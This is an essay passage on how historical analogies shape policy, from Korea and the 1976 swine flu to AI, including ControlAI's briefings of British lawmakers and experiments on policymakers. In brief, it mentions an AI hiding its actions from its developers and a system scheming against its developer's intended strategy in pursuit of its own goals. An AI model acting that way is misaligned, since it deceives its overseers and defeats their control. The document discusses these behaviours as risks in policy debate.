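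Korea shows how a comparison can affect the choice among options. In 1950 American troops saved South Korea from a communist invasion, but China entered the war when the troops advanced towards its border. Johnson's advisers therefore saw Korea as a reason to intervene in Vietnam, but cautiously. In July 1965 Johnson considered options from withdrawal to calling up the reserves and putting the country on a war footing. He chose to send many more troops without calling up the reserves, and kept the ground war out of North Vietnam. Khong argues that the Korean precedent explains this middle course better than a general wish to stop communism, which would have justified several of the stronger options.

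An essay on AI metaphors from the Rockefeller Foundation presents Munich as the argument for escalation and Korea as a quagmire to avoid. In Khong's account, Munich and Korea were both arguments for intervening, and Dien Bien Phu was the warning. People can evidently draw opposite lessons from the Korean War, as they do from the dodo's extinction.

Sceptics reply that leaders choose a policy for other reasons, such as power or domestic politics, and then look for a precedent to justify it. Johnson's note is good evidence against the simplest version of this view, since he had no audience to persuade, but people also justify decisions to themselves. Keeping the reserves at home spared Johnson a fight in Congress the summer he was trying to pass Medicare and the Voting Rights Act, so domestic politics and the Korean precedent both favoured the same choice. Khong's evidence shows convincingly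 that officials had the comparisons in mind, but it is weaker on whether they would have chosen differently without them.

Leaders have a reason to justify their choices with comparisons. Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024), in *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, ran three experiments with 4,444 Americans, who read about a president's response to a foreign policy problem. When the president cited a historical precedent, the share who thought he had chosen the best strategy rose by 7.4 percentage points. Citing experts worked about as well. A politician who publicly compares AI to the bomb may therefore believe the comparison or just expect it to persuade voters.

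### Listing likenesses and differences

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May taught officials at Harvard how to use history. Their book *Thinking in Time* (1986) recommends that officials, before discussing what to do, separate what they know from what is unclear and what they presume. They should then write down how the present case is like and unlike each precedent that anyone has mentioned. There may be several. When South Korea was invaded, for example, President Truman recalled Manchuria, Ethiopia and Austria in the 1930s, according to Neustadt and May's account, which is quoted in the online magazine The Good Men Project.

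In an October 1964 memorandum, George Ball, a senior State Department official, listed differences between the wars in Korea and Vietnam. He pointed out that in Korea the United States had a mandate from the United Nations, troops from many other countries, a stable government to defend and a clear invasion to repel. In South Vietnam it had none of these. Each difference was relevant because it affected the chance of success, but the administration still escalated the following year.

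Neustadt and May also studied a warning of mass death. In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of swine flu, and health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, which had killed tens of millions. President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. More than 40 million people received the vaccine that autumn, but the pandemic never came, and the government stopped the programme after some recipients developed a rare paralysing illness. Russell Alexander, a public health professor who advised the government, had asked early on what new evidence would change the plan. Neustadt and May recommend putting "Alexander's question" to any group about to act on a precedent. If officials had answered it, they might have made the vaccine but stored it unless the virus spread.

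The question suits AI well. A lawmaker who fears another atomic bomb, or expects another printing press, could say in advance which findings would change their mind, such as an AI hiding its actions from its developers, or several years without such a case. The Fort Dix case also shows why the 1918 flu was a tempting precedent. It made the stakes vivid but gave very little indication of how likely this virus was to spread, and storing the vaccine would have cost less than vaccinating 40 million people.

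### The printing press or the atom bomb

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the one-sentence statement on extinction appeared, Sam Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, opened by asking whether AI would be like the printing press, which he said spread knowledge and power to ordinary people and led to greater liberty. "Or is it going to be more like the atom bomb?" he asked, describing the bomb as a great breakthrough whose terrible consequences still haunt people. He said that nobody in the room knew, and that the answer was partly up to Congress and the American people.

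Altman replied in his testimony, "We think it can be a printing press moment," and added that people would have to work together to make it one. Later in the hearing he cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent for global rules. He used the printing press to describe what AI could do for people and the nuclear agency to describe how governments should handle it. The two comparisons are compatible because they answer different questions on Khong's list.

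Hawley's question concerned severe harm and said nothing about extinction. It also left out the possibility that AI might be like both or neither.

Hawley went on to propose strict rules. In September 2023 he and Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's Democratic chairman, published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of the most advanced models. Two years later they introduced a bill to have such models tested in a programme at the Department of Energy, which also looks after the country's nuclear warheads. The nuclear comparison may have influenced that choice, but the department also runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and employs many scientists who could do the testing, so the senators might have chosen it anyway.

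At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres also mentioned that people had compared AI to the printing press. He added that printed books took more than fifty years to become widely available in Europe, whereas ChatGPT reached a mass audience within two months. Neustadt and May wanted officials to point out differences like this one. In September 2026, according to the Associated Press, the Council heard warnings about AI directly from Altman and Dario Amodei.

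### Briefing British lawmakers

Hearings show which comparisons politicians use but seldom what changed their minds. The most detailed record of attempts to persuade lawmakers comes from ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Its staff had no contacts in the British parliament when they began approaching members in late 2024, mostly in writing. Leticia García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes the first meetings, which lasted about 45 minutes and which she usually held with a colleague. The lawmakers included members of both houses and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

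She estimates that 80–85% of them knew AI mainly from occasional use of chatbots. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. She expected that if she simply said AI might cause extinction, they would ask how, and she did not think an adviser from a campaign group had the standing to convince them. So she began with the 2023 statement, including its comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and gave them the list of signatories. Lawmakers read the names, and some remarked on Bill Gates. She then explained why people who build AI might be worried about it.

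This approach relies on the authority of the people who compared AI risk with nuclear war, and García Martínez attributes its effect to their names. Some lawmakers objected that chief executives talk about danger to attract investment. She answered that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely, and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to warn the public.

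She recommends more ordinary comparisons for arguing about policy. Engineers have to show that a bridge can carry several times its expected load, drug companies have to complete trials, and regulators must certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. If AI is comparable to these high-risk industries, its developers should also have to prove it is safe. Lawmakers usually understood this, but she warns that an example can take over the conversation, as when a member of parliament spends the time meant for AI discussing how officials approve medicines.

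Lawmakers had lived through the harms of social media themselves, and some saw that precedent as a reason to act earlier on AI. Others were defeatist, asking how a government that could not get videos of suicides off the internet was supposed to manage something as powerful as AI. García Martínez replied that this failure was the reason to act before a technology is released.

She doesn't mention the dodo, gorillas or conquered peoples in either account. But she reports that some people assumed an AI would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers, a misunderstanding the dodo comparison is meant to correct. She explained to them that a system might work out that its developer's intended strategy doesn't serve the system's own goals.

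### What the signatures show

After each explanation, ControlAI asked the lawmaker to support a public statement. The statement begins by noting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and chief executives have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It then says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers asked had agreed to support it.

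By February 2026, more than 100 people had signed a text containing the word "extinction", although staff and lawmakers who saw an early version had predicted that nobody would. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, concludes that campaigners should not drop a central message because a few people advise against it. By that February she had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to lawmakers in person and the rest to their staff. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to find. After 40 or 50, existing supporters began to introduce colleagues, and new ones came more easily. She expected big differences between parties but found that a lawmaker's background mattered more, such as whether they had studied computer science or worked on environmental problems.

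The result refutes the prediction about the word. It is weaker evidence of what lawmakers believe, because the first sentence of the statement only reports what experts have said, and a lawmaker could sign it while doubting that AI will kill anyone. Labour had also promised binding regulation of the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, so its members were partly asking their own government to keep a promise. Lawmakers heard the nuclear comparison in the briefing, but the ControlAI text they signed omits the 2023 statement's reference to pandemics and nuclear war.

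ControlAI is an advocacy group reporting its own results. It had no comparison group and didn't test different explanations on different lawmakers, so we can't tell from its numbers which part of the briefings worked, or whether they worked better than a short letter would have. People who accept a meeting with a stranger about AI are probably more interested in the subject than those who ignore the email. García Martínez herself names two outside causes of the growing support, the spread of sexual deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development.

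In 2026 lgonza and a co-author posted a partly independent assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum that compares the campaign with eight earlier British ones. They disclose that both belong to a volunteer group that some ControlAI staff founded, that much of their data came from ControlAI, and that ControlAI commented on their draft. They count 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, after sixteen months of work by about three full-time advisers. Of the lawmakers who had not supported the campaign before a meeting, about 48.5% signed.

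They rank ControlAI at or near the top for speed. Their closest comparison is Zero Hour, a campaign for a climate and nature bill, which gained the support of 246 members of the two houses of Parliament in about five and a half years. But the ranking depends on whom you count. About a quarter of ControlAI's supporters sit in the devolved legislatures, and about half of the rest are in the House of Lords, which leaves some 46 members of the House of Commons, or roughly 35 a year. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 members of the Commons in a single year. ControlAI's pace is still impressive, because the People's Pledge had a sympathetic press and a public that mostly agreed with it already, whereas hardly any politician anywhere had taken a position on extinction by AI when ControlAI began.

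The assessment compares campaigns rather than messages, so it cannot show whether talk of extinction helped ControlAI or held it back. All eight earlier campaigns were fairly successful, and a proper test of speed would include some that failed.

### From signatures to laws

In December 2025, members of the Commons used debates and articles to call for a ban on superintelligence. The following month, the House of Lords discussed superintelligence in two debates, one of them about an international moratorium. In March 2026 the Labour member Alex Sobel, a supporter of the campaign, proposed an amendment to a government bill on cyber security. ControlAI gave input, and the amendment had eleven co-sponsors from three parties. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened severe harm to human life, critical infrastructure or national security.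 The Commons had not yet considered the amendment when lgonza's assessment appeared.

The briefings probably contributed to this, since several of the politicians involved had signed the statement and the group helped to draft the amendment. But a government gives up little by holding a debate, and members propose many amendments that never become law. The Big Ask, a climate campaign that began in 2005, collected the signatures of 412 members of the Commons on a symbolic motion, and the Climate Change Act followed in 2008. About 200,000 people had written to their representatives in support. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list have sent more than 10,000 emails, but according to the assessment these led to only five to ten signatures.

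The companies mostly talk to ministers. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and the co-author found at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its allies, compared with about one for ControlAI. Ministers have to meet companies to do their jobs, so the figure doesn't prove undue influence. But ministers control what the government proposes, and a persuaded backbencher can only press them to act. García Martínez recalls a lawmaker who interrupted her to ask what he could do, because he could go home "very aware" and still not know what to do.

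### Experiments on lawmakers

Researchers can run controlled studies on policymakers, even about nuclear war. For *Atomic responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 103 members of the British parliament and 826 American and British government employees who worked on policy. Participants imagined that they were their country's national security adviser and read a fictional memorandum. It said that Iran had killed thousands of their troops in missile strikes that included nerve agents, and that their leader was choosing between a nuclear and a conventional response. A random half of the parliamentarians read that 81% of the public supported a nuclear response, and the rest read that 81% opposed one.

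| Likely to advise a nuclear strike | Public opposed | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|
| British parliamentarians | 19% | 35% |
| British government employees | 26% | 42% |
| American government employees | 34% | 57% |

The difference among parliamentarians narrowly missed statistical significance, probably because the sample was small. Opinion polls made less difference in a second scenario, in which North Korea had already used nuclear weapons. Smetana and colleagues also cite experiments on other uses of force, in which polls shifted the views of Israeli legislators, British parliamentarians and American military officers by 15 to 19 points.

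This matters for ControlAI because García Martínez shows lawmakers polls as well as comparisons. One of them, which ControlAI commissioned from YouGov, found that 79% of British people wanted an AI regulator. The experiments suggest that such figures may be influential, but they compared overwhelming support with overwhelming opposition, and a campaigner chooses which polls to show. Participants also knew that they were advising an imaginary leader, and real advisers might behave differently.

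No experiment on lawmakers or the public appears to have varied a historical comparison for AI. The nearest on lawmakers is *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), in which Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank that emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and others only introduced the think tank. Stories drew legislators to the think tank's material about as well as expert information did, and both did better than the introduction alone. The study measured interest rather than opinion, and it tested stories about AI, not comparisons with the bomb.

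The main obstacle to testing comparisons on lawmakers would be how few lawmakers there are. Reliably detecting an effect as large as the one Blair and colleagues found among the public, 7.4 points, would take about 700 people in each group, and the House of Commons has only 650 members. Even if García Martínez had used the atomic bomb in half of her 140 briefings and the aircraft in the other half, she could have reliably detected only a difference of about 24 points or more in the share who signed. Email experiments like the Schiffs' avoid this problem, because a campaign can write to every legislator in several countries, choose the comparison in each message at random and count who agrees to a meeting.
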